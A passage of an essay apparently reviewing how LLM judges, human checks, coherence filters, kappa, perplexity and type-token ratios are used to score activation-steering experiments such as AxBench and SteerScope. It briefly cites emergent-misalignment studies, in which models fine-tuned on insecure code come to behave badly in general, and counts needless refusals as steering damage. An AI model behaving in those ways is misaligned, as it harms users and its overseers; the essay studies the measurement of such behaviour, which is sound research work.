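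*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also uses these judges, but it multiplies the two labels for each answer and then averages the products. This gives the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, and avoids the problem with multiplying the overall rates. Xenos and colleagues do multiply those rates, so the two papers' combined scores aren't directly comparable.

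### Scores for personality traits

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) applied steering to character traits. How sycophantic a response is can't be determined from a reference answer, so this kind of work depends on an LLM judge. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the method, reports that the original researchers checked their judge against human ratings.

Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings supports its scores for steered text only if the people rated steered text. A researcher can get a villainous response by steering the model or by telling it to play a villain, but a model told to play a villain still writes ordinary sentences. Good agreement on role-played responses wouldn't show that the judge can score a steered response that starts with a threat and ends by repeating the same words.

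In *Steering at the Source* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini scores each response once for the trait and once for coherence. The paper computes each score as a weighted average of the judge's 20 likeliest answers, rather than using the single number the judge writes. If the judge puts a weight of 0.6 on 70 and 0.4 on 80, the score is 74. This allows finer distinctions but can hide uncertainty. A response that the judge confidently rates 50 gets the same score as one for which it is evenly split between 0 and 100. Strange text seems more likely to produce such a split, and a researcher who keeps only the average can't detect it.

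The way researchers choose texts for human comparison can also make agreement look better than it is. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, people compared pairs in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. Suppose a person's rating of each text typically differs from the judge's score by 15 points, at random. The errors for two texts combine to about 21 points, so if the judge's scores were 50 points apart, the person would agree with its ranking about 99% of the time. With an equally accurate judge, agreement would be about 68% if the gap were only 10 points, as it might well be for neighbouring steering strengths.

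*Steering at the Source* checked the judge against three human raters, using ten pairs of texts per persona for each score. For the trait comparison, both texts in a pair had coherence scores between 80 and 100. This keeps incoherent text from distracting the raters, but the check therefore can't show whether trait scores remain accurate as the text deteriorates. With only ten pairs, the true agreement rate could also be as low as 74% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval), even if the raters agreed with the judge on all ten.

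*PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality steering, provides a broader check. Three experts rated 200 responses chosen to cover the full range of trait expression. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini's, and a judge from another company did equally well. This is strong evidence that the judge can distinguish weak expression of a trait from strong expression, but it is little evidence about coherence, which the experts didn't rate. The wide range of responses also raises the correlation. If the judge's scores had a standard deviation of 30 points in this sample and only 10 in a later experiment, the same amount of disagreement would lower the correlation from 0.91 to about 0.59.

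*Persona Dosing* (2026) compared a new steering method with another and repeated the scoring with three newer judges (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna). All three gave the new method's text higher coherence scores, by 11.7 to 16.1 points on average. No judge's scores showed a clear difference in how closely the two methods hit the intended trait level. The coherence result therefore doesn't depend on a single judge, although the three LLMs could still share a bias that people don't have.

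### What happens when the judge removes broken text

A trait score means little for an incoherent response, so researchers often discard responses with low coherence scores before computing anything else. This is common in work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, comes to behave badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), for example, drops responses with a coherence score of 50 or less and counts the rest as misaligned if they score below 30 for alignment. Some of its experiments use a coherence cut-off of 99.

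The resulting rate describes only the responses that survive the filter. Strong steering breaks more responses, so the rates at two strengths can describe very different fractions of what the model wrote. Here is an invented example with 200 responses at each strength:

| Strength | Coherent | Coherent and misaligned | Share of coherent responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 2% |
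| 2 | 180 | 54 | 30% | 27% |
| 4 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 12% |

Between strengths 2 and 4, the misalignment rate doubles if we divide by the coherent responses, but falls by more than half if we divide by all responses. Both rates are valid. The first is the chance that a coherent response is misaligned, and the second is the chance that the model produces a response that is both coherent and misaligned. But a reader can't tell from the 60% figure alone that it is based on only 40 of 200 responses.

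*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses as its main measure the share of all responses that are both coherent and misaligned. As steering strength increased, this share rose and then fell. It fell because very few responses were still coherent, and at the highest strength all of those were misaligned. When the study's fine-tuned models weren't steered, the coherence filter removed none of their responses, and the lowest coherence score among 2,100 responses from one of them was 70. A filter that removes nothing from unsteered models can therefore still determine the result on steered ones.

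The filter can even make steering appear to increase misalignment when it doesn't. Suppose that half of the prompts ask for opinions and half ask for explanations. At every steering strength, 40% of the opinions are misaligned and none of the explanations are. Under weak steering, all 100 responses of each kind pass the filter, so the misalignment rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Strong steering breaks long explanations more easily than short opinions, so only 80 opinions and 20 explanations pass. The rate rises to 32 out of 100, or 32%, although steering made neither kind of response more misaligned. A researcher could detect this by comparing strengths separately for each kind of prompt, but only if they knew which kinds to separate.

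The cut-offs are also somewhat arbitrary. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses 50 for coherence and 30 for misalignment. It points out that the reported rate depends on both, because the first determines which responses get scored and the second determines which of those count as misaligned.

Filtering whole settings instead of single responses can cause the same problem. For personality traits, Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect among the steering strengths whose fluency and relevance scores both reach 85. When they raised this threshold to 90, the average improvement for RepE, an older steering method, rose from 11% to 14%. A stricter threshold leaves fewer strengths to choose from, so it can't improve the best score for any single trait. The average rose because no strength met the new threshold for one trait on one model, which removed RepE's worst trait from the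 average. Xenos and colleagues explain this and advise reading the averages alongside the number of traits included.

A safer approach is to limit how much text the filter can remove. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tried a range of strengths for each direction and used the highest one that kept the model's incoherence score at or below 10%. If no more than a tenth of the responses are missing, they can't change the result much. Suppose that 10% are incoherent and 40% of the rest are misaligned. The misalignment rate for all responses is then between 36%, if none of the missing ones would have counted as misaligned, and 46%, if all of them would have. For strength 4 in the invented example, the same calculation gives a range of 12% to 92%. The limit works only if the judge recognises incoherent text at the strengths tested, so researchers have to check its agreement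 with people at each strength.

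## AxBench and its three-part score

Researchers can score incoherent responses zero instead of discarding them, so that the average at each steering strength covers the same number of responses. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) does this. It compares ways of making two Gemma models, with two and nine billion parameters, bring a given concept into their answers. Prompting (asking the model to mention the concept) beat every other method, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of features that researchers can amplify one at a time, were not competitive.

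Later steering experiments have copied AxBench's scoring method, often with the same judge, so a consistent error in that judge would affect many of their results as well as AxBench's own.

### Three grades for each response

The judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It gives each response three separate grades of 0, 1 or 2: one for expressing the concept, one for relating to the instruction and one for fluency. It must write a short explanation before each grade.

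Wu and colleagues split the score for two reasons. When a single prompt covered all three parts, the judge tended to ignore a missing concept, so steering that had done nothing could still look successful. If the score left out relevance to the instruction, a model could "cheat" by writing fragments related to the concept instead of an answer.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use the same three grades in SteerScope, a larger evaluation suite. The table summarises their prompts:

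| Grade | What earns a 2 | What the judge must ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The concept is clearly present | Grammar, logical coherence, fluency |
| Instruction | The topic is clearly and directly related to the request | Grammar, coherence, informativeness |
| Fluency | The language is almost perfect | Completeness, relevance, coherence with the wider context, informativeness |

Narrow instructions like these should make judges less likely to mix qualities, which Chehbouni and colleagues criticised. The fluency prompt also lists repetition, which SummEval's definition left out, as a reason for a 0.

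All three prompts exclude coherence, so no grade covers it. Suppose someone asks how to bake bread, and the concept is suspension bridges. A response that alternates good sentences about flour with good sentences about steel cables could earn a 2 on every grade. The exclusion seems deliberate, because when *AxBench* had GPT-4o-mini write example responses for training the steering methods, it asked for the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". The three grades can show whether a concept appeared without damaging the sentences or losing the topic, but not whether the answer makes sense as a whole or is true.

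### What one misread grade can do

AxBench combines the grades for concept ($C$), instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$) with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any grade is 0, the overall score is 0. With three grades of 0, 1 or 2, only five results are possible:

| Grades, in any order | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
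| 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Any grade of 0 | 0 |

The harmonic mean gives 0 to a response with grades of 2, 2 and 0. An ordinary average would give it 1.33, even if the 0 meant it was unreadable. E-rater's weighted sum had the same weakness as the ordinary average.

But the harmonic mean also magnifies some of the judge's errors. If the judge misreads that fluency of 0 as a 1, the overall score jumps from 0 to 1.5, whereas an ordinary average would rise by only a third of a point. Confusing a 1 with a 2 never changes the overall score by more than 0.5. The overall score therefore depends most on whether the judge can tell broken text from awkward text.

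Such errors could matter even if they were uncommon. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1, which learns its vector by training, had an average overall score of 0.543 on AxBench's 500 concepts, compared with 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.165 for sparse autoencoders. A method whose responses were all unreadable but otherwise earned full marks would also score 0.165 if the judge gave 11% of them a fluency score of 1 instead of 0. This case is extreme, since badly broken text would often lose the topic too. The judge can also make the opposite mistake and reduce an acceptable response's overall score to 0. But under strong steering, most of the true scores are already 0, so most errors can only raise the average.

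Ordinary text may get a fluency grade closer to 0 than one would expect. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) applied AxBench's scoring procedure to two Llama and two Gemma models that were prompted, with their activations unaltered, and found average fluency grades between 1.06 and 1.12. Under the rubric, a 1 means noticeable errors or awkward phrasing. The judge seems to give middling fluency grades to plenty of normal text. Awkwardness from forcing an unrelated concept into the answers is a less likely explanation, because Yang and colleagues found that prompting lowered fluency by only 0.014 points on the smaller Gemma model and 0.042 on the larger one. If the judge does grade normal text this way, a slightly harsher reading is enough to turn a decent response's overall score into 0.

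### Averaging in the wrong order

The overall score also depends on the order of calculation. AxBench and SteerScope take the harmonic mean for each response and then average the results. *MetaSteer* appears to average each of the three scores first and then take the harmonic mean. On the larger Gemma model, its method averaged 1.42 for concept, 1.58 for instruction and 1.58 for fluency, and its published overall score of 1.52 is the harmonic mean of those averages. The same calculation reproduces all twelve of its overall scores on AxBench, to within rounding.

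Suppose that half of a model's responses express the concept perfectly but don't answer the question, with grades of 2, 0 and 2. The other half answer the question but leave out the concept, with grades of 0, 2 and 2. Every response has an overall score of 0, so AxBench's method gives 0. Averaging each grade across responses first gives 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first has the same fault as multiplying overall rates of truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA. It gives credit for responses that ignore the question, which the instruction grade should prevent.

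Averaging first can never give a lower result than averaging last, so *MetaSteer*'s overall scores may be too high compared with AxBench's, though they may still rank the methods correctly. The *MetaSteer* method, which learns small changes to a model's attention weights instead of adding a vector, scored higher overall than prompting on all six models tested, by 0.06 to 0.65 points. Averaging last would probably not eliminate the largest of these gaps, but it might eliminate the smallest.

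### Five people, thirty texts each

Yang and colleagues report a check of AxBench's judge against human scores. Five people each scored 30 steered responses produced by six methods on the larger Gemma model. The correlation was 0.57 among the people and 0.58 between the judge and the people. Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

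Their description doesn't specify whether all five people scored the same 30 responses. There must have been some overlap, because correlating two people's scores requires responses that both have scored. If at least two people scored every response, there were between 30 and 75 different responses, so the total of 150 scores is a generous upper limit on the sample size.

To get a confidence interval for a correlation $r$, statisticians usually convert it with Fisher's formula:

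$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The standard error of $z$ is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ independent texts. A correlation of 0.58 gives a $z$ of 0.66. With 30 texts, the 95% interval is 0.66 plus or minus 0.38, which converts back to correlations between 0.28 and 0.78.

| Different texts | 95% interval around 0.58 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.28 to 0.78 |
| 75 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| 150 | 0.46 to 0.68 |

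With 30 texts, the judge could be much worse or much better than a person. Even with 150, the match between 0.57 and 0.58 would be partly a coincidence, because the two numbers could easily differ by a tenth if the check were run again.

### What matching noisy raters proves

If both correlations are accurate, and each person's score is the true quality of the text plus an independent error, then the correlation of 0.57 between two people is the share of the variation in their scores that comes from true quality. One person's correlation with true quality is the square root of 0.57, or about 0.75. If the 0.58 compares the judge with one person at a time, the judge's correlation with true quality is 0.58/0.75, or about 0.77. On these assumptions, the judge is as good as a typical rater, and much better than a correlation of 0.58 suggests.

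If the 0.58 instead compares the judge with the average of all five people, the judge would be clearly worse than one person. Averaging cancels some of the individual errors, so the average would correlate with true quality at about 0.93, and the judge at only 0.62.

The errors may not be independent either. People could all give too much credit to a response that uses the concept's exact words, and a judge with the same habit would agree with them for a bad reason. Some of the disagreement may also be legitimate. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where people can reasonably rate the same item differently, although researchers usually merge those ratings into one correct answer. AxBench could produce many such cases. For example, one concept in its larger training set is "terms related to programming errors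 and error handling". If a bread recipe ends with advice on fixing common mistakes, a 0 and a 1 both seem defensible.

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a single correlation can hide how automatic labels differ from human ones. For a harmonic mean, the most important difference it can hide is in the level of the grades. Suppose that people give six responses fluency grades of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the judge gives them 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the judge has passed all three responses that people graded 0. If each response's other two grades were 2, the judge's fluency grades would raise the average overall score from 0.75 to 1.75. A table showing how often the judge gave a 1 where people gave a 0 would reveal this error.

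A modest correlation on single texts matters less when a benchmark averages over thousands of them. The danger is that the judge's errors may differ between methods. Prompting produces ordinary prose, while a strong steering vector may produce fragments, and the judge may score one too high and the other too low.

The human check was too small to detect whether the judge favored one method over another. If all the raters saw the same 30 responses, divided evenly among the methods, there were five from each method. If the judge's errors in the overall score have a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference in average error between two methods would have a margin of about ±0.87 points. With 25 different texts per method, the margin would be 0.39. ReFT-r1 and difference-of-means vectors were only 0.30 points apart on the benchmark, so in either case a bias large enough to create that whole gap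 could go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would require about 375 texts per method.

The comparison between prompting and sparse autoencoders is more reliable because the gap is much larger. Judge error would have to be large and consistently favor one method to reverse the ranking.

### Choosing the strength by its score

AxBench also uses the judge to choose the steering strength. For each concept, it tries a range of strengths on half of the instructions and picks the one with the highest overall score. It then reports the score for that strength on the other half.

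This split keeps lucky measurements from inflating the final score. Suppose that 14 strengths are equally good, with a true average of 0.5, and that the average measured on a few instructions typically misses the true value by 0.3. The highest of the 14 measured averages will be about 1.0. When the researcher tests that strength on new instructions, the expected result falls back to 0.5. The split matters for AxBench because it chooses a strength separately for each concept, using only a small number of responses. AxBench also ran the judge at a temperature of 1, which adds randomness, so the same response could get a different grade if judged again.

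The split doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time. Consider another invented example with two strengths:

| Strength | True average | Judge's average, first half | Judge's average, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At strength 3, every response mentions the concept and stays on topic but is unreadable, and the judge gives half of them a 1 for fluency instead of a 0. Those responses score 1.5 overall and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.75. The researcher picks strength 3 over a usable setting because its average is higher, and scores on the second half of the instructions appear to confirm the choice.

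Choosing the best of 14 strengths is far weaker optimization against a judge than choosing the best of thousands of responses, as Gao and colleagues did with reward models. But the text in a strength sweep varies more in kind, from ordinary prose to text that has completely broken down, so the sweep is quite likely to include whatever kind the judge overrates. Having people, or at least a different judge, score the second half could reveal a consistent error.

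SteerScope doesn't split the instructions. Yang and colleagues pick one strength for each method using the same responses they report, and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. Luck should matter little, because each average covers about 5,000 responses across 500 concepts, but a consistent error matters as much as it does in AxBench. They also tried most steering methods at 14 strengths and prompting at only one setting, so an error of this kind could favour steering but not prompting.

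### Using AxBench's check for new experiments

Yang and colleagues cite AxBench's correlations as support for using its judge in SteerScope, along with benchmarks that don't need a judge. They didn't collect new human ratings.

AxBench's check covered six methods on one model, while SteerScope tests 23 methods on two models. SteerScope also words its prompt for the concept grade differently, and it runs its judge at a temperature of 0, which makes the grades more consistent. None of these changes is obviously harmful, but Messick's requirement of fresh evidence for each new setting seems especially reasonable when the original evidence consists of 30 texts per person.

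In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples used to train the steering methods and then graded the results. A method that learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini's style might gain an advantage if the judge gives higher scores to text like its own. SteerScope improves on this by taking its training examples from DeepSeek-V3.2, a different model from its judge. *MetaSteer* trained its method on AxBench's examples and then applied AxBench's scoring, so it may have had this advantage. Prompting involves no such training, so the advantage could account for part of *MetaSteer*'s lead over prompting.

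Xenos and colleagues collected new human ratings of AxBench responses, which are a better basis for trusting a judge than citing the original correlation again.

### SteerScope's comparison with prompting

SteerScope measures how strongly a method expresses the concept and what else it damages. The damage score is the average of 11 separate measures, each rescaled so that 0.10 means a loss of a tenth of the possible range. GPT-4o-mini produces only some of the numbers:

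| Measure | How SteerScope scores it |
|---|---|
| Concept expression | GPT-4o-mini |
| Relation to the instruction, fluency | GPT-4o-mini |
| Unsafe answers, needless refusals | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Knowledge, truthfulness, language understanding, two kinds of social bias | The model's own probabilities for fixed answers |
| Mathematics, precise formatting instructions | Automatic answer checks |

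No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. Stronger steering generally increased both concept expression and damage. A-PSR, which varies the steering strength from token to token, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with damage scores of 0.11 and 0.12. It does better than prompting on AxBench's overall score alone, but not when the comparison includes the wider damage.

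The damage half of this result hardly depends on GPT-4o-mini's grades. On a subset of 50 concepts, A-PSR lowered the instruction grade by 0.198 points and the fluency grade by 0.104 on the larger model. Rescaled and averaged with the other nine measures, these losses contribute about 0.014 to the damage score of 0.12. On the smaller model, the two grades contribute about 0.025 of the 0.11. Without them, the average loss on the remaining measures would be roughly 0.13 for the larger model and 0.10 for the smaller one.

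Yang and colleagues also tested whether their result depended on weighting the 11 measures equally. They drew a million random sets of weights. In 99.83% of draws for the smaller model and 99.92% for the larger, no other method, at any strength, both expressed the concept more and did less damage than prompting. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, the figures were still 88.6% and 92.1%.

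The two safety measures may understate the damage. A steered model that answers a request for bomb-making instructions with gibberish hasn't given an unsafe answer, and one that answers a harmless request with gibberish hasn't refused, so a model can look safer because it is broken. On the larger model, the ranking of methods by needless refusals correlated weakly or even negatively with most of the other rankings. This would be expected if that measure missed broken text, though other explanations are possible.

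Concept expression depends entirely on the judge, and changing the weights can't test it. If GPT-4o-mini gives steered text too much credit, the true comparison is even worse for steering, and the conclusion stands. The conclusion is at risk only if the judge gives steered text too little credit, which could happen when the steering is subtle. In the prompting method, the model is told to refer to the concept even where it is out of place, so the concept will usually be obvious. Under the rubric, a concept that is present but not obvious scores only 1. A vector that changed a response's outlook without naming the concept might therefore lose to prompting even if it did what the researcher wanted.

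SteerScope includes a control that addresses part of this. Yang and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training examples before computing a difference-of-means vector, so the vector had no systematic connection to the concept. On the larger model, this random vector raised the concept grade by 0.034 points, compared with 0.457 for the properly labelled version. The judge evidently doesn't award concept points for just any disturbance. But the random vector also lowered fluency by only 0.026 points, so the text was probably close to normal. A random vector strong enough to break the text would better test whether the judge still gives low concept grades when the concept is missing.

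The judge matters more for SteerScope's results in other languages. After training on English examples, most methods expressed the concept about as strongly in responses to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, but the responses often got worse in other ways. On the smaller model, difference-of-means steering lowered the fluency grade by 0.26 points in English and by an average of 0.58 in the other four languages. Yang and colleagues compare each steered response with an unsteered one in the same language, which corrects for a judge that is generally harsher on Korean, but not for one that is harsher on broken Korean than on broken English. The human check they cite gives no separate results by language.

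## Twelve hundred texts scored by people and by a judge

AxBench's human check was too small to show whether its judge favours the text of some methods over others. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) adapted AxBench's three grades for another judge and compared its scores with human scores on about 1,200 texts.

### The experiment

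They used Qwen3 in three sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3. Each came in a base version, which continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. They tried to make a model write about one of 60 concrete concepts, such as carrots, socks or golf, in response to short, unrelated prompts such as "Tell a story".

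They compared five ways of doing this. For prompting, they told the model that it specialised in the concept, and for fine-tuning, they trained it on 400 sentences about the concept. The other three were steering methods that used the same 400 sentences: Inference-Time Intervention, a difference-of-means method called CAA, and Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts activations so that their distribution resembles the one the concept sentences produce. The texts were at most 100 tokens long. In a separate task, they tried to stop the models writing toxic text in response to prompts designed to provoke it.

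The judge was OLMo2-32B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters. AxBench's judge explains each grade before giving it, but this one gave the grade first, because Macocco and colleagues found that its grades then agreed better with people's scores. They therefore used the same human scores to choose the prompt and to check it. With only two orders to choose between and over a thousand texts, this can't have inflated the agreement much.

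The six researchers divided 1,200 randomly chosen texts among themselves and graded them using the judge's instructions, without knowing which model or method had produced each one. They also graded 200 texts from the toxicity task. The blinding was probably imperfect, since people who study steering can guess the source of a text that repeats a word like "carrot" in every clause.

### Match rates and kappas

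Macocco and colleagues report how many texts got the same grade from the person and the judge, and how many got grades one or two points apart. Converted to percentages, their counts are:

| Grade | Same | One point apart | Two points apart | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 83.5% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 84.5% | 14.2% | 1.3% | 0.620 |
| Following the instruction | 68.8% | 27.4% | 3.8% | 0.456 |
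| Absence of toxicity | 86.0% | 14.0% | 0% | 0.856 |

The counts in the first three rows add up to 1,188 rather than 1,200, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even if all 12 missing texts were disagreements, the match rates would fall by less than one percentage point.

The judge matched people slightly more often on fluency than on the concept, and made fewer two-point errors, yet its kappa for fluency is much lower. The formula for linear kappa shows why:

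$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average distance between the person's grade and the judge's. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average distance after shuffling the judge's grades among the texts. For the concept, the observed distance is 0.21 points, and the published kappa implies a chance distance of about 0.96. For fluency, the observed distance is 0.17 and the chance distance is 0.44. Shuffled fluency grades would still have matched fairly well, which happens when most texts get the same grade. For example, if people and the judge had each given 85% of the texts a 2, 5% a 1 and 10% a 0, the chance distance would be about 0.44.

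*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same effect. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on whether the dog was fit for breeding in 53 cases (88%). Nearly all the dogs were fit, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data to make the two verdicts about equally common, while keeping the number of agreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

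The lower kappa reflects a real disagreement, though. The vets agreed well on healthy eyes but badly on unhealthy ones. They both judged one dog unfit but disagreed about seven others. In a steering experiment, broken text is the rare category and the one the fluency grade most needs to identify.

The published counts don't show exactly how well the judge identifies texts that deserve a 0 for fluency, because they combine disagreements between 0 and 1 with disagreements between 1 and 2. Confusing a 0 with a 1 distorts AxBench's overall score far more than confusing a 1 with a 2. All 15 of the two-point disagreements on fluency involve a 0, and any number of the 169 one-point disagreements could too. The judge and the person therefore disagreed about whether a text deserved a 0 at least 1% and at most 15% of the time. A full three-by-three table of grades would give the exact figure.

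For comparison, the researchers all graded another 30 texts, and kappa between pairs of them averaged 0.82. The judge agreed with people on the concept nearly as well as they agreed with each other. It seems to have done worse on fluency, but the 0.82 is an average over all the grades, so people's kappa for fluency alone could be lower. The raters were colleagues who had designed the study together, so strangers would probably agree less.

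### A definition in place of an answer

The low kappa for following the instruction comes largely from 176 texts that people scored 1 and the judge scored 2. These account for nearly half of all the disagreements on this grade. In the paper's example, the prompt is "Explain a belief" and the model defines what a belief is. The judge treated this as a good answer, but the human raters thought the model had only elaborated on the prompt when it should have picked a belief and explained it.

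Macocco and colleagues say that agreement on instructions is close to agreement on the other grades once one allows for this mismatch. Counting the 176 texts as matches would indeed raise the match rate from 68.8% to 83.6%, but excusing the most common error would raise any judge's match rate. The rubric in their appendix also explicitly assigns a 1 to a text that is only a "further specification of the instruction, rather than a genuine answer". If the judge had that wording when it graded these texts, it failed to apply the rule, and adding a sentence to a rubric may not be enough to fix a known fault.

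The judge gave 72% of all texts its top instruction grade, a 2, which Macocco and colleagues attribute to a strong positive bias. That share alone isn't evidence of leniency, because most of the texts might have deserved a 2. The human grades are better evidence. People gave a 1 to 176 of the texts that the judge gave a 2. If the judge also gave a 2 to 72% of the texts that people graded, or about 855 texts, then roughly a fifth of those grades were too high by the human standard.

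This leniency probably biases comparisons between methods, because it cancels out only if every method produces definitions equally often. Suppose that an unsteered model defines the prompt's key word in 30% of its answers, and a model steered toward carrots does so in 10%. If the judge adds a point each time, it inflates the unsteered average by 0.3 and the steered average by 0.1, so steering appears to harm instruction-following by 0.2 points more than it really does. The bias could favour steering instead if the vector makes the model more encyclopaedic.

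### What a loop about carrots scores

On the base models, the steering methods that successfully introduced the concept also made the text much less fluent. Macocco and colleagues attribute at least part of this loss to repetition. For example, with carrots as the target, Linear-AcT made SmolLM3 repeatedly write "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

Under the rubric, a text like this can correctly get the best grade for the concept, because every clause mentions carrots, and the worst grade for fluency. A researcher who reported only the concept grade could therefore count a complete breakdown in fluency as a success.

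The concept grade is somewhat debatable, because the rubric describes a 2 as "stronger and more natural integration", and a loop doesn't read naturally. Xenos and colleagues also found this wording ambiguous. Their human raters tended to mark down concepts that seemed out of place, so the researchers told them that "natural" meant how well the concept fitted into the sentences, not whether it suited the request.

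The toxicity grade has a similar gap. The judge and the human raters both had to score toxicity alone, so a meaningless text without insults should get a 2 under the rubric. All three steering methods removed toxicity better than prompting and fine-tuning did, and some of that advantage could come from text too incoherent to be toxic. The instruction grade might have helped to detect this, but the judge's safety training often prevented it from returning one for these texts. The kappa of 0.856 shows that the judge applied a narrow definition of toxicity much as people did, not that the steered models gave acceptable replies.

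### Why perplexity misses repetition

Running a large judge on every text is expensive, so Macocco and colleagues also tested cheaper measures. Steering researchers have often used perplexity to check fluency. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, here OLMo2-13B. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

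If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values are supposed to mean more natural text.

Repetition lowers perplexity because repeated text is easy to predict. If a model writes a ten-token sentence in which each token has a probability of 1/20, then repeats it nine times with a probability of 0.9 for each token, the perplexity falls from 20 to about 1.5, which looks like a large improvement. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that in ordinary language models, a single earlier occurrence of a sentence made its words more probable in over 90% of cases, and each further repetition raised the probability again.

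Across Macocco and colleagues' experiments, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with the judge's fluency grades. A few of their examples show how perplexity fails as a measure of fluency. The last column is a measure of the concept that takes little compute. A small model turns the text and the word "carrot" into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them.

| Text | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" |
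|---|---|---|
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.699 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.224 |
| A fact about London | 14.41 | −0.001 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamins | 5.15 | 0.542 |
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 | 0.600 |

The loop has the best perplexity of the five, and the short, grammatical question has the worst. The loop also has higher concept similarity than the sensible sentences about carrots.

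Earlier work had found both parts of this. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports that pasting a text two, three or four times lowered its perplexity. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured perplexity on text from models with altered activations, found that it didn't match coherence, and set the results aside as not particularly meaningful.

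Perplexity can still be useful despite a rank correlation of 0, because rank correlation only detects a steady rise or fall. Very low perplexity can indicate a loop and very high perplexity can indicate gibberish, with good prose in between. An experimenter could pick texts from both extremes for a person to read. But the loop and the plain sentences about vitamins are less than a point apart in perplexity, so no cut-off will separate them reliably.

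### Counting distinct words

Of the measures that take little compute, the type-token ratio best matched the judge's fluency scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This ratio is the number of distinct words in a text divided by its total number of words. The carrot sentence has ten words, six of them distinct, so its ratio is 0.6. Ten copies of it have a ratio of 6/100, or 0.06.

The ratio works well here because these steering methods mostly fail by repeating themselves, but it would be little help with other failures. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph leaves the ratio unchanged, and a list of random words with no repeats scores 1, the maximum. The ratio also tends to fall as texts get longer, because writers reuse words like "the", so it is a fair comparison only between texts of similar length. Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be sensitive enough for future methods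 that do subtler damage. They also suggest trying to improve steering by training it to maximise the ratio. That would probably reduce loops at first, but it would expose the ratio to the kind of optimisation that made Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models unreliable.

One reason to be careful with the 0.81 is that it compares 48 averages rather than single texts. Each average covers one of the eight model versions with one of the five methods or with none. Averaging over thousands of texts removes nearly all the random error, so a measure can rank methods well and still be unreliable for a single response. For example, the concept similarity measure had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's concept grades across the averages. For single texts, its mean was 0.20 where the judge gave a 1 and 0.39 where the judge gave a 2. If the values are roughly normally distributed, about one in nine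 of the texts graded 2 scored below the average text graded 1.

The other reason is that Macocco and colleagues compared measures such as the type-token ratio and perplexity with the judge's grades, not with people's. Nobody has measured how well the judge's average fluency grades correlate with human averages. If that correlation were 0.9, the type-token ratio's correlation with human averages could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.98, depending on whether it shares the judge's errors, and perplexity's could be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.44. The finding that perplexity tracks fluency poorly is therefore fairly safe, and the reason for it is well understood. The finding that the type-token ratio can replace the judge still needs to be checked directly against human grades.

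### How much of the sample was heavily steered

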